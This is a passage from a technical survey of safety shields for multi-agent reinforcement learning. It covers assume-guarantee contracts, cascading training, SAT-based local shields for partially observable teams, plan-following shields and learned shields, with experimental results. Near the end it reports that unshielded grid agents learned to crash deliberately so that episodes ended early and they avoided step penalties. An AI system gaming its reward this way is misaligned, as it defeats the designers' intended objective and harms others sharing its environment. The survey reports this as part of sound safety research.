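Suppose the first program promises that c is always 0 and the second that d is always 0. Each keeps its promise if the other does, and both variables stay at 0. Now suppose they promise instead that c and d will eventually be 1. Again each keeps its promise if the other does, but both variables stay at 0, so both promises fail.

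The first pair of promises works because "always 0" is a safety property. One program would have to break its promise first, while the other was still keeping its own, and neither program can do that. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, so there is no step at which a program breaks it, and the argument has no first violation to rule out.

Assume-guarantee contracts for safety also require a safe starting state. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, consider nine road junctions, each with a controller that prevents congestion at its own junction as long as the neighbouring junctions are clear. If all nine start out congested, every assumption is false, so every controller fulfils its contract while the traffic stands still. The reasoning is sound only by induction, which requires that all junctions start clear and that, whenever all are clear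 at one step, each controller keeps its junction clear at the next. Kazemi and colleagues use such contracts to train controllers separately and to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the whole network succeeds, but they do not build shields.

### Promises in a fixed order

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling avoid circular arguments by ordering the agents so that each may rely only on the promises of those before it.

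The main example is a line of cars behind an uncontrolled leader. Each following car brakes, coasts or accelerates once per second. Its agent observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between the two cars. This distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

The method projects the model onto these three variables to keep the computation small. The projected model contains every change the agent could observe, wherever the other cars are and whatever their agents do. A shield for the projected model is therefore also safe in the full system, much as a grid shield is safe for every point in a cell.

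The method also has to project the safety rule onto each agent's observations. The restricted projection treats an observation as safe only if every state consistent with it is safe. A plain projection requires only one such state to be safe, which can let agents violate the rule together. Suppose two agents each control a switch, see only their own switch and must never both be at 1. An agent at 1 is safe when the other is at 0, so under the plain projection both shields allow 1 and the agents can reach the forbidden state. The restricted projection rules out 1 for both agents.

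Local shields for restricted projections always keep the whole system safe, but they may not exist. In the line of cars, only the last car has one. Any other car could be hit from behind, which would bring both cars to a halt. The car in front of them could then reverse into them, since the model allows negative speeds. Letting the agents see the gap behind them would not help, because they still couldn't control it.

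With promises, the construction works as follows:

1. Choose a promise for each agent, so that all the promises together imply the specification, and number the agents.
2. For agent i, remove from the model all behaviour that the promises of agents 1 to i − 1 rule out.
3. Project the remaining model onto what agent i observes, and compute an ordinary shield for its promise.

The cars in the line are numbered from the back. Car 1 assumes nothing and promises to keep its distance from car 2. The shield for car 2 may then ignore collisions from behind, so car 2 can make the same promise about car 3, and so on.

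The proof follows the same order. The first agent's shield works whatever the other agents do. The second agent's shield works as long as the first agent keeps its promise, which the first shield ensures. Each later agent's shield likewise relies only on promises that earlier shields enforce.

Local shields take much less time to compute than a central shield. With two controlled cars behind the leader, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the full range of gaps, a local shield took 6.5 seconds. Since all the following cars have the same task, the researchers could use copies of this shield for all nine followers in a line of ten cars.

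A person still has to choose the promises and the order. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call finding good promises an art and leave automating it to future work.

### Training the agents one after another

Cascading learning trains the agents one at a time and freezes each agent's policy before training the next. An agent can start training only when the policies of all the agents that influence its observations are frozen, so these influences must not form a loop.

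A car's observations depend on the car in front, so the car directly behind the leader learns first. Cars further back could influence it only by hitting it, which the shields prevent. Training therefore runs from front to back, although the shields' assumptions run from back to front.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling prove that each agent trains on the same distribution of observations it will encounter when the whole team is running. Agents that train later cannot change this distribution. If each agent finds its best policy, and that policy is unique, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning no agent can do better without making another do worse. The total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each agent minimises only its own cost. For example, a car that brakes and accelerates sharply to keep its own gap small may force the cars behind it to leave larger gaps.

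The second test was a chemical plant with ten production units and two consumers. Each unit has a storage tank and can open or close three inflows, but it cannot stop others from drawing on its tank. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run dry. Unit 9, one of these two, cannot guarantee this alone because its outside supplier delivers less than its consumer may demand. The researchers therefore made every unit promise not to run dry. Units 1 to 3 rely only on outside suppliers, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down to the consumers. Computing the local shields took less than a second.

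The table shows the lowest average cost for each method. In the line of cars, the cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. In the plant, it is the price of material from outside suppliers. MAPPO is a standard algorithm for training several agents. Here, its agents had no shield but received penalties for violations.

| Method | Line of ten cars | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading learning with local shields | 26,435 | 172 |
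| One policy for all agents, with local shields | slightly below 71,871 | 292 |
| MAPPO without a shield | 16,854 | 291 |

Shielded cars that act at random had a cost of 71,871. A single policy for the whole team learned almost nothing in the line of cars, probably because it had too many joint actions to choose from. Cascading learning reached an average gap of about 29 metres. The best MAPPO policy kept the cars closer together, but at the risk of crashes. Other MAPPO runs often ended with costs above 100,000, mainly from penalties. In the plant, cascading learning clearly had the lowest cost.

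### Certifying all the promises at once

Some teams have no suitable order. If two units in the plant supplied each other, each could promise not to run dry only by relying on the same promise from the other. The contract shields of Adalat and colleagues allow such loops because a program checks all the promises together.

Every promise is a safety property in linear temporal logic. The program tests a proposed contract in five steps:

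1. Check that the promises together imply the team's specification.
2. Translate each promise into an automaton that enters a bad state once the agent has broken it.
3. Combine the environment's model with all the automata. Each state of this product records the state of the environment and the status of every promise.
4. Start with all the product's states. Discard those in which an agent has broken a promise. Also discard every state in which it is impossible to give each agent a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions is certain to lead to a remaining state. Repeat until nothing changes.
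5. Accept the contract if the initial state remains.

Step 4 uses the backward marking from safety games but also requires every combination of the agents' listed actions to be safe, as Melcer and colleagues' local shields do. Adalat and colleagues call the set of these combinations a rectangle. The states that remain after the marking form the greatest fixed point, the largest set in which the agents can stay forever by each choosing independently from a suitable list.

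For each surviving state, the program stores one rectangle and gives each agent its own side as a pre-shield. If several rectangles qualify, the program takes one with the most listed actions in total. Two robots beside a free cell have two equally large rectangles, each giving a different robot the right of way, and a promise by one robot to stay out can determine which one applies.

### Why the circular argument is sound

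The proof is by induction over time steps. Step 5 ensures that the run starts in the surviving set. Suppose the current state is in this set. Each agent picks an action from its list, so the joint action is in the stored rectangle. The program has checked that every possible outcome of every joint action in that rectangle is in the surviving set, so the next state is too.

The run therefore never leaves the set. No state in the set has a broken promise, so all the agents keep their promises forever, and the promises imply the specification. At each step, an agent relies only on the others having kept their promises so far and choosing from their lists now. If two chemical units supplied each other, the check would succeed only if both started with enough stock and choosing from their lists always left enough for the next step.

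*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) uses a similar induction for panels of language models that reason in synchronised rounds, but the paper mainly presents a system design rather than a complete formal proof.

The induction does not extend to liveness promises, because a run can stay in the set forever without reaching a goal. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) solves this problem for two agents by requiring that each agent be able to keep its promise without any help from the other. Only an agent's own goal may depend on the other's promise.

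In their example, two factory robots must both visit the same loading cell repeatedly. The first robot cannot reach its goal if the second parks there, so the program requires the second to keep leaving the cell. It then works out what the second robot needs from the first, and continues until the requirements, written as strategy templates, are compatible. The program always finds a contract if the robots can achieve both goals by cooperating, and nobody has to write the promises by hand. The result is a set of possible controllers for each robot. Anand and colleagues do not test these controllers as shields for learning agents.

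### Holding the doors open

In the Pressure Plate benchmark, two holders stand on plates to keep two doors open for a runner, on a grid of 7 by 4 cells. In temporal logic, the requirement that the runner have a way back until it reaches the goal is

G((¬Z ∧ (I₀ ∨ A₀)) → B₀) ∧ G((¬Z ∧ (I₁ ∨ A₁)) → B₁).

Z means the runner has reached the goal. Iₖ means the runner is in door k, Aₖ means it is beyond door k, and Bₖ means it has a route back.

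Without promises, the runner's shield has to keep the runner out of both doorways. The contract adds a promise from each holder not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal. The runner promises to satisfy the full specification.

Suppose the first holder is on its plate and the runner is about to enter the open door. In the product, every action that takes the holder off the plate before the runner reaches the goal leads to a broken promise, so the holder's list excludes those actions. The door therefore stays open and the runner keeps its route back, so the runner's list can include the move through the door.

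The promises don't require the holders to walk to their plates, because a holder that never reaches its plate has not abandoned it. The agents learn to do this from their rewards, which encourage each holder to approach its plate.

This contract is not circular, because a holder can stay on its plate whatever the others do. An ordered proof could therefore put the holders first and the runner last. Pressure Plate shows that promises are useful, but not that a team needs circular ones.

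### Choosing a contract for its reward

Many contracts may be safe, but they can lead to very different rewards. Before training, the program checks a list of candidate contracts and stores the certified ones in a library. During training, a bandit algorithm chooses among them, trying to find the contract with the highest reward while using the others as little as possible.

The agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the algorithm records their average team reward. It first tries every contract in the library. After that, it picks the one with the highest value of

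average reward + β × √( ln(1 + M) / N ).

N is the number of blocks the agents have trained under the contract, and M is the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts with few trials, and β determines how strongly. Older blocks have less weight in all three quantities, because the agents keep learning and an early result may no longer reflect what they can achieve.

A stricter contract may work better than the most permissive one, because it can rule out enough poor combinations of actions to help the agents learn to coordinate. The algorithm therefore compares contracts by reward, regardless of how many actions each allows.

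The agents may change contracts only between episodes. A state that is safe under one contract may lie outside the surviving set of another, so a change mid-episode could leave the agents without a valid list. Each new episode starts from a state that the check has covered, so the induction can begin again. The agents must communicate between episodes to agree on the contract, but not while they act.

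### Results on six benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with two or three agents. The table's third column shows whether independent local shields exist, meaning shields that satisfy the specification whatever the other agents do.

| Benchmark | Team specification | Independent shields exist | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Two cars keep a safe gap behind the car ahead | yes | 12,001 | 22 |
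| Flatland | No train gets into a deadlock | yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to collect food without the partner it needs | yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector | Nobody blocks a route reserved for another agent | no | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE | No empty robot blocks one that carries a requested shelf | no | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | no | 2 | 1 |

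In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, independent shields fail because whether one robot blocks another depends on both robots' actions in the same step. The empty robot can reach states where none of its actions is safe against every move by the other robot.

In tasks where independent shields exist, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with independent ones, and nearly as much as a shielded learner that controls the whole team. In the other three tasks, the contracts made it possible to build usable local shields for specifications that independent shields cannot enforce. The evidence on reward is limited, since each setting had only three training runs of a million steps.

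The search found few new promises relative to the number of candidates. The researchers wrote the basic statements for each task themselves, such as "this holder has not abandoned its plate", and the program combined them into short formulas. In five of the tasks, only one or two contracts in the library required more than the team's specification. In RWARE none did, so the benefit there must have come from computing the agents' lists together.

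### What the guarantee depends on

Adalat and colleagues prove that if at least one certified contract in the library permits the best safe policy overall, that policy is also the best one available under the library. If no contract permits it, the agents cannot reach it however long they train. Even if one does, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the bandit algorithm or the agents will find it. In five of the six benchmarks, the search for contracts stopped at a preset limit, so it may have missed better ones.

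Checking all the promises together also takes a lot of computation, because the product contains the state of the whole team. Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that any circular rule that examines each component separately must either accept some false conclusions or reject some true ones, so this computation is hard to avoid.

The two versions of the car example differ in scale. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling shielded nine following cars with gaps of up to 200 metres and speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second. Adalat and colleagues' version has two following cars, gaps of up to 20 and speeds between 0 and 2. The ordered method can handle the larger problem because it computes shields without building a model of the whole line of cars, but it requires promises that can be put in order.

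Both methods lose guarantees if an agent's shield is missing. If one holder's shield fails, or a person takes over the holder and steps off the plate, the runner may be trapped even though its own shield is working. Independent shields, where they exist, do not have this weakness. In an ordered contract, the failure of one shield leaves the guarantees of all earlier agents intact, because their proofs do not rely on it. In a circular contract, every agent's guarantee may depend on every other agent's shield, so no group of agents is protected in this way.

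Finally, each agent must be able to work out its own list from the active contract and what it has observed. It doesn't need to know the other agents' lists, but its own list may depend on their progress on their tasks. In Pressure Plate, the runner may enter a doorway only when the door is open. If it could see neither the door nor the plate, it could not tell which list applied. The contract would be safe in theory, but the agents could not carry it out without communicating.

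## Several agents that each see only part of the state: local shields for decentralized POMDPs

A local shield works without communication only if its agent can tell from its own observations which actions it may take. This is easy when all agents see the same safety-relevant facts, but in many teams they don't. Two robots approaching a blind corner from different corridors each see only their own corridor, so neither can tell whether the other is there.

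The standard model for such a team is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it so that the transition probabilities and the team's reward depend on the joint action, and each agent receives its own observation. Each agent must choose its actions based only on the history of its own observations.

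### Why several partial views are harder than one

A single agent knows what it has done and seen, so it can keep track of the set of states it might be in, called its belief support. In a team, the next state also depends on the other agents' actions, which the agent doesn't know. It therefore has to allow for every action the other agents' shields might have permitted, which depends on what those agents have seen.

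Melcer illustrates the problem with four states. Agent 1 knows that the state is A or C. If it is A, agent 2 considers A and B possible, and if it is C, agent 2 considers C and D possible. Agent 1 can rule out B and D, but it still has to work out what it would do in them, because agent 2 chooses its actions with those states in mind. Agent 2 has to reason about agent 1 in the same way, so this reasoning has no natural stopping point.

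A single agent can also replace its whole history with a belief about the current state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that agents in a Dec-POMDP generally have no such summary.

### What no algorithm can decide

Distributed synthesis is the problem of finding one program for each of several processes so that together they satisfy a specification. In 1990, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved it undecidable for specifications in linear temporal logic, even with two processes that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate.

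Finkbeiner and Schewe's *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* shows that distributed synthesis is undecidable for an arrangement of processes if and only if the arrangement contains an information fork, meaning two processes that each receive information the other cannot fully work out. The robots at the blind corner form such a fork. A pipeline has no fork, because everything that reaches a later process has already passed through the earlier ones.

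Restricting the specification to safety makes synthesis decidable only in some cases. *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) shows that synthesis is decidable for certain simple safety formulas when the processes share no inputs, but becomes undecidable for the same formulas if a third process receives the inputs of two others. Without the operator "next", synthesis is decidable for a broad class of specifications under every arrangement of processes, but describing how agents move from one step to the next normally requires that operator.

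Communication may not help either if it is unreliable. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two processes that send each other everything they know in every round, over a link that may lose one of the two messages but never both. Synthesis is still undecidable, even for safety formulas, because a sender cannot tell whether its latest message arrived, and this uncertainty can keep growing. Synthesis is decidable exactly when the permitted patterns of loss let the processes repeatedly agree on a common value within a bounded time.

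These results rule out a program that, for every environment, either finds local shields or correctly reports that none exist. A program could still succeed in particular environments, or search completely among shields with limited memory. If each shield can remember only the last few observations, there are finitely many candidates, so a program could in principle try them all. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) makes the same point about programs of limited size.

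Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman consider how hard it is to find the best policy when agents act for a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. The problem is P-complete for an MDP, PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, and NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. No polynomial-time algorithm therefore exists for the Dec-POMDP, and Bernstein et al. expect any algorithm to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

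The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two random positions on a large grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules. The agents can be sure never to lose a point only if they agreed on a complete valid tiling in advance. A small model can describe an enormous grid because the positions arrive as binary numbers. The lost point is the only reward in the model, so the problem is already this hard when the team only has to avoid failure, as a shield must.

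Some special cases are easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is NP-complete if the agents' combined observations reveal the state and no agent affects how another moves or what it observes.

### A convention for a blind corner

Agents that cannot see each other can still be safe if they agree on a convention in advance. Suppose both robots have reached the corner. Each can go or wait, and they crash if both go. Sometimes a forklift follows robot 2 so closely that robot 2 will be hit if it waits. Neither robot can see the forklift or the other robot.

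| Situation | Safe joint actions (robot 1, robot 2) | Largest safe lists |
|---|---|---|
| No forklift | (wait, wait), (go, wait), (wait, go) | Robot 1 may go or wait and robot 2 waits, or robot 1 waits and robot 2 may go or wait |
| Forklift behind robot 2 | (wait, go) | Robot 1 waits and robot 2 goes |

The two situations look the same to each robot, so each needs a single list that is safe in both. If the designer gives robot 1 the right of way when there is no forklift, robot 2 has to wait in one situation and go in the other, so no single action works in both. If robot 2 has the right of way instead, the lists are compatible because robot 1 always waits and robot 2 always goes.

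This convention prevents every crash, but robot 1 can never cross. It has to wait even when robot 2 is far away, because the corner looks the same to it either way. If there were no forklifts and each crossing took one step, a clock visible to both robots would solve the problem. Robot 1 could have the right of way in even steps and robot 2 in odd ones.

### Finding conventions with a SAT solver

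Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, present a method that finds such conventions automatically. Their full paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), describes it as the first shielding method, to their knowledge, for Dec-POMDPs in general. It works as follows:

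1. Compute a central shield.
2. For each state, find all the ways to give each agent a list of actions such that every combination is safe and no list can grow.
3. Choose one of these divisions for each state. After an observation, an agent may take only the actions on its list in every state that could have produced that observation. The choices must leave every agent at least one action after every observation.
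4. Add any further actions that keep all combinations safe.

A naive version of step 3 arbitrarily picks a division for each state, then checks whether any agent has an empty list. It can fail even when a better choice exists, as with right of way for robot 1 in the forklift example. Trying every combination of choices is impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

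Melcer and colleagues therefore turn the choice into a Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. Some variables record which division each state uses, and the others record which actions each agent may take after each observation. The formula has three parts:

- Every state uses one of its divisions.
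- If a state's division excludes an action for an agent, the agent may not take that action after any observation the state can produce.
- Every agent has at least one allowed action after every observation.

The forklift example needs seven variables, three for the divisions and four for the robots' actions. The forklift situation has only one division, which excludes "go" for robot 1 and "wait" for robot 2. The solver must then allow robot 2 to go, so it has to give robot 2 the right of way in the other situation too.

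The agents don't need to reason about each other's beliefs while they act. Whatever the true state is, each agent's list contains only actions from that state's division, so every combination of listed actions is safe. As with contracts, this holds only if every agent follows its shield.

A shield may still exist when the solver finds no solution. The agents may need more memory than the shield allows. The formula also covers every state that the central shield permits, including states the team would never reach with suitable local lists.

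The method adds memory by treating the last few observations as a single observation. In the momentum task with hidden velocity, the solver finds a shield when the memory includes one past observation, but finds none without memory.

### Experiments with limited sight

In one environment, Nearby-Obs, two agents move through grid maps and see each other only when they are at most two cells apart. Agents farther apart cannot collide in the next step, so the states an agent cannot tell apart all allow the same actions. Even the naive method found shields in this environment.

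On the ISR map with random starting positions, unshielded agents committed 113 violations per 100 test episodes, while shielded agents committed none. This test doesn't reliably rank the shields by reward, because the full and short versions of the paper disagree on which shield did better. Averaged over 50 training runs, agents earned 45 with the solver's shield and 62 with a central shield in the full paper, but 81 and 66 in the short version.

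The Flashlight environment is harder because two agents see only neighbouring cells and must move at every step, so they may step into the same cell without having seen each other. Each has a flashlight that extends its view to five cells for one step and then has to recharge. Tripakis and Amato (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, explain that the agents can act freely just after a flash but must become more cautious as their uncertainty grows. Only the solver-based method found local shields for this environment.

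The table shows average returns on a 6-by-6 grid with random starting positions. The last column also gives the number of violations per 100 test episodes in brackets. Shielded agents had no violations.

| Recharge time | Local, no history | Local, one past step | Local, two past steps | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 steps | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
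| 5 steps | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

Memory helped the agents much more when the flashlight took five or six steps to recharge than when it took three or four. Even with a memory of two past steps, they earned less reward than agents with a central shield.

On a 10-by-10 grid with a recharge time of two steps, agents whose local shields remembered one past step earned a reward of 57, compared with 17 for agents with a central shield. With a recharge time of four steps, they earned −55, compared with 39. Melcer and colleagues conclude that their shielded agents perform about as well as, or better than, agents with a central shield or no shield. That is too favourable for Flashlight, where local shields often reduce reward a lot.

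Adding memory also takes a lot of computation, as these figures for the solver-based method on a laptop show. Melcer and colleagues did not try remembering two past steps on the larger grid.

| Grid | Past steps | SAT variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0 | 15,106 | under 0.1 s |
| 6 by 6 | 1 | 602,990 | 3 s |
| 6 by 6 | 2 | 25,841,806 | 273 s |
| 10 by 10 | 0 | 127,296 | 0.6 s |
| 10 by 10 | 1 | 5,763,840 | 53 s |

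Each additional step multiplied the number of variables by about 40. At that rate, a third past step on the small grid would need about a billion variables.

### Shields that follow a written plan

Remembering recent observations doesn't help agents that always observe the same thing. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each shield its own memory so that it can follow a plan the designer wrote.

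The designer writes the plan in a small formal language. The basic instruction is "the next state must be in this set, then continue with the rest of the plan". A plan can also branch according to the current state, repeat itself, end successfully or fail. Software then builds the shields in three stages:

1. It translates the plan into an automaton that records how far the plan has progressed.
2. It combines the automaton with the model of the environment to form a global shield, which gives each agent a list of actions such that every combination follows the plan. If several divisions are possible, it chooses one with the most joint actions.
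3. It builds a local shield for each agent. This shield tracks every state the global shield might be in, given the agent's own observations, and allows only actions that are on the agent's list in all of them.

The local shields resemble belief-support shields, but they track the progress of the plan as well as the state of the environment. In the example that Yang and Yoshida call "Blind Agents", two agents on a small grid see nothing useful. The plan lists three successive states that lead both agents to their targets without a collision. Each agent's shield only has to count the steps and allow the right move at each one.

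Yang and Yoshida check the finished shields with PRISM, a program that computes the lowest and highest probabilities of failure over all policies the agents might follow. For the blind agents, the highest probabilities of a collision and of getting stuck are both zero. The check is useful because, if the plan has failed on one branch, that branch places no restriction on an agent that still considers other branches possible.

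The more general tests used randomly generated grids with obstacles. Each agent saw the cells within a given radius and the rough direction of its target. Two agents collided only if they ended a step in the same cell, so they could swap places without penalty. One plan, P₁, required every next state to be safe. The other, P₂, had a separate branch for each combination of observations, so the shield did not have to find actions that were safe in all possible situations at once.

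The agents chose at random among their allowed actions and never collided under either shield. The table shows how often all agents reached their targets, with other outcomes in brackets.

| Grid and agents | Radius | No shield | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4, two agents | 2 | 27.3% (72.7% collided) | 5.1% | 92.9% |
| 4 by 4, two agents | 1 | as above | 5.5% | 90.6% |
| 4 by 4, two agents | 0 | as above | 4.6% | 29.5% (32.5% stuck) |
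| 4 by 4, three agents | 2 | 3.1% (96.9% collided) | 0.9% | 53.3% (2.2% stuck) |
| 4 by 4, three agents | 1 | as above | 0.6% | 25.6% (41.4% stuck) |

P₁ often forced the agents to stay in place, so they rarely reached their targets. P₂ worked very well for two agents that could see their surroundings. With less information or a third agent, its shields got stuck in up to 41 per cent of runs. The zero collision rate doesn't show what would happen to the agents in those runs afterwards.

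One likely cause is that the program divides the joint actions separately for each situation, much like Melcer and colleagues' naive method. Yang and Yoshida suggest using a SAT solver for this step in future.

Agents were also trained on 3-by-3 grids, where no shield got stuck. Those with the P₂ shield reached their targets most often, whether they had trained with it or received it afterwards. With P₁, even trained agents did little better than random ones.

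The method's main limits are the effort of writing a good plan and the size of the shields. A global shield can have a state for every set of environment states, and a local shield can have a state for every set of states of the global shield, so local shields can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the model.

### Learning a shield without a model

Both methods need a model of the environment and a specification. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer and colleagues instead train neural networks to predict which actions are safe, using only a signal that reports each violation.

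One network per agent gives each of its actions a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows actions that score above 0.5. During training, the program combines these scores into a prediction for the joint action:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min( F₁(s, a₁), …, Fₖ(s, aₖ) ) ).

D is another network, which can mark a joint action as safe even if some agent's list excludes it. The program trains F to be close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. F is never lower than the smallest individual score, so if F is correctly below 0.5 for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent's score is also below 0.5. That agent's shield then blocks its part of the joint action.

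For example, two robots crash only if both enter the same free cell. The networks could give "enter" a score of 1 for the first robot and 0 for the second, so the combined score for both entering is correctly 0. The second robot can also enter safely alone, and D can record this without changing either robot's list.

The program also divides each agent's scores by the highest one, so at least one action always scores 1 and the shield never blocks every action.

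Melcer and colleagues tested the method on a grid map and in the cooking game Overcooked, with ten training runs for each setting. In both, violations fell to zero as training progressed. On the grid, unshielded agents first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and so spared them the small penalty for each further step. The learned shield soon prevented these collisions. In Overcooked, the shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents that received large penalties for collisions learned nothing useful.

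A learned shield cannot guarantee safety during training, because the networks need examples of violations to learn from. It cannot guarantee safety afterwards either, because the predictions may be wrong in situations that were rare in training. The method also assumes that every state has a safe action, which is often false for agents with momentum. And because the shield changes while the agents learn, the agents lose the convergence guarantee that a fixed shield preserves.

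The method doesn't yet apply to Dec-POMDPs either, because every agent must see the full state. Melcer and colleagues doubt that giving the networks a memory of past observations would be a theoretically justified remedy. When agents see different things, the safety of a joint action is no longer related so simply to their individual scores.
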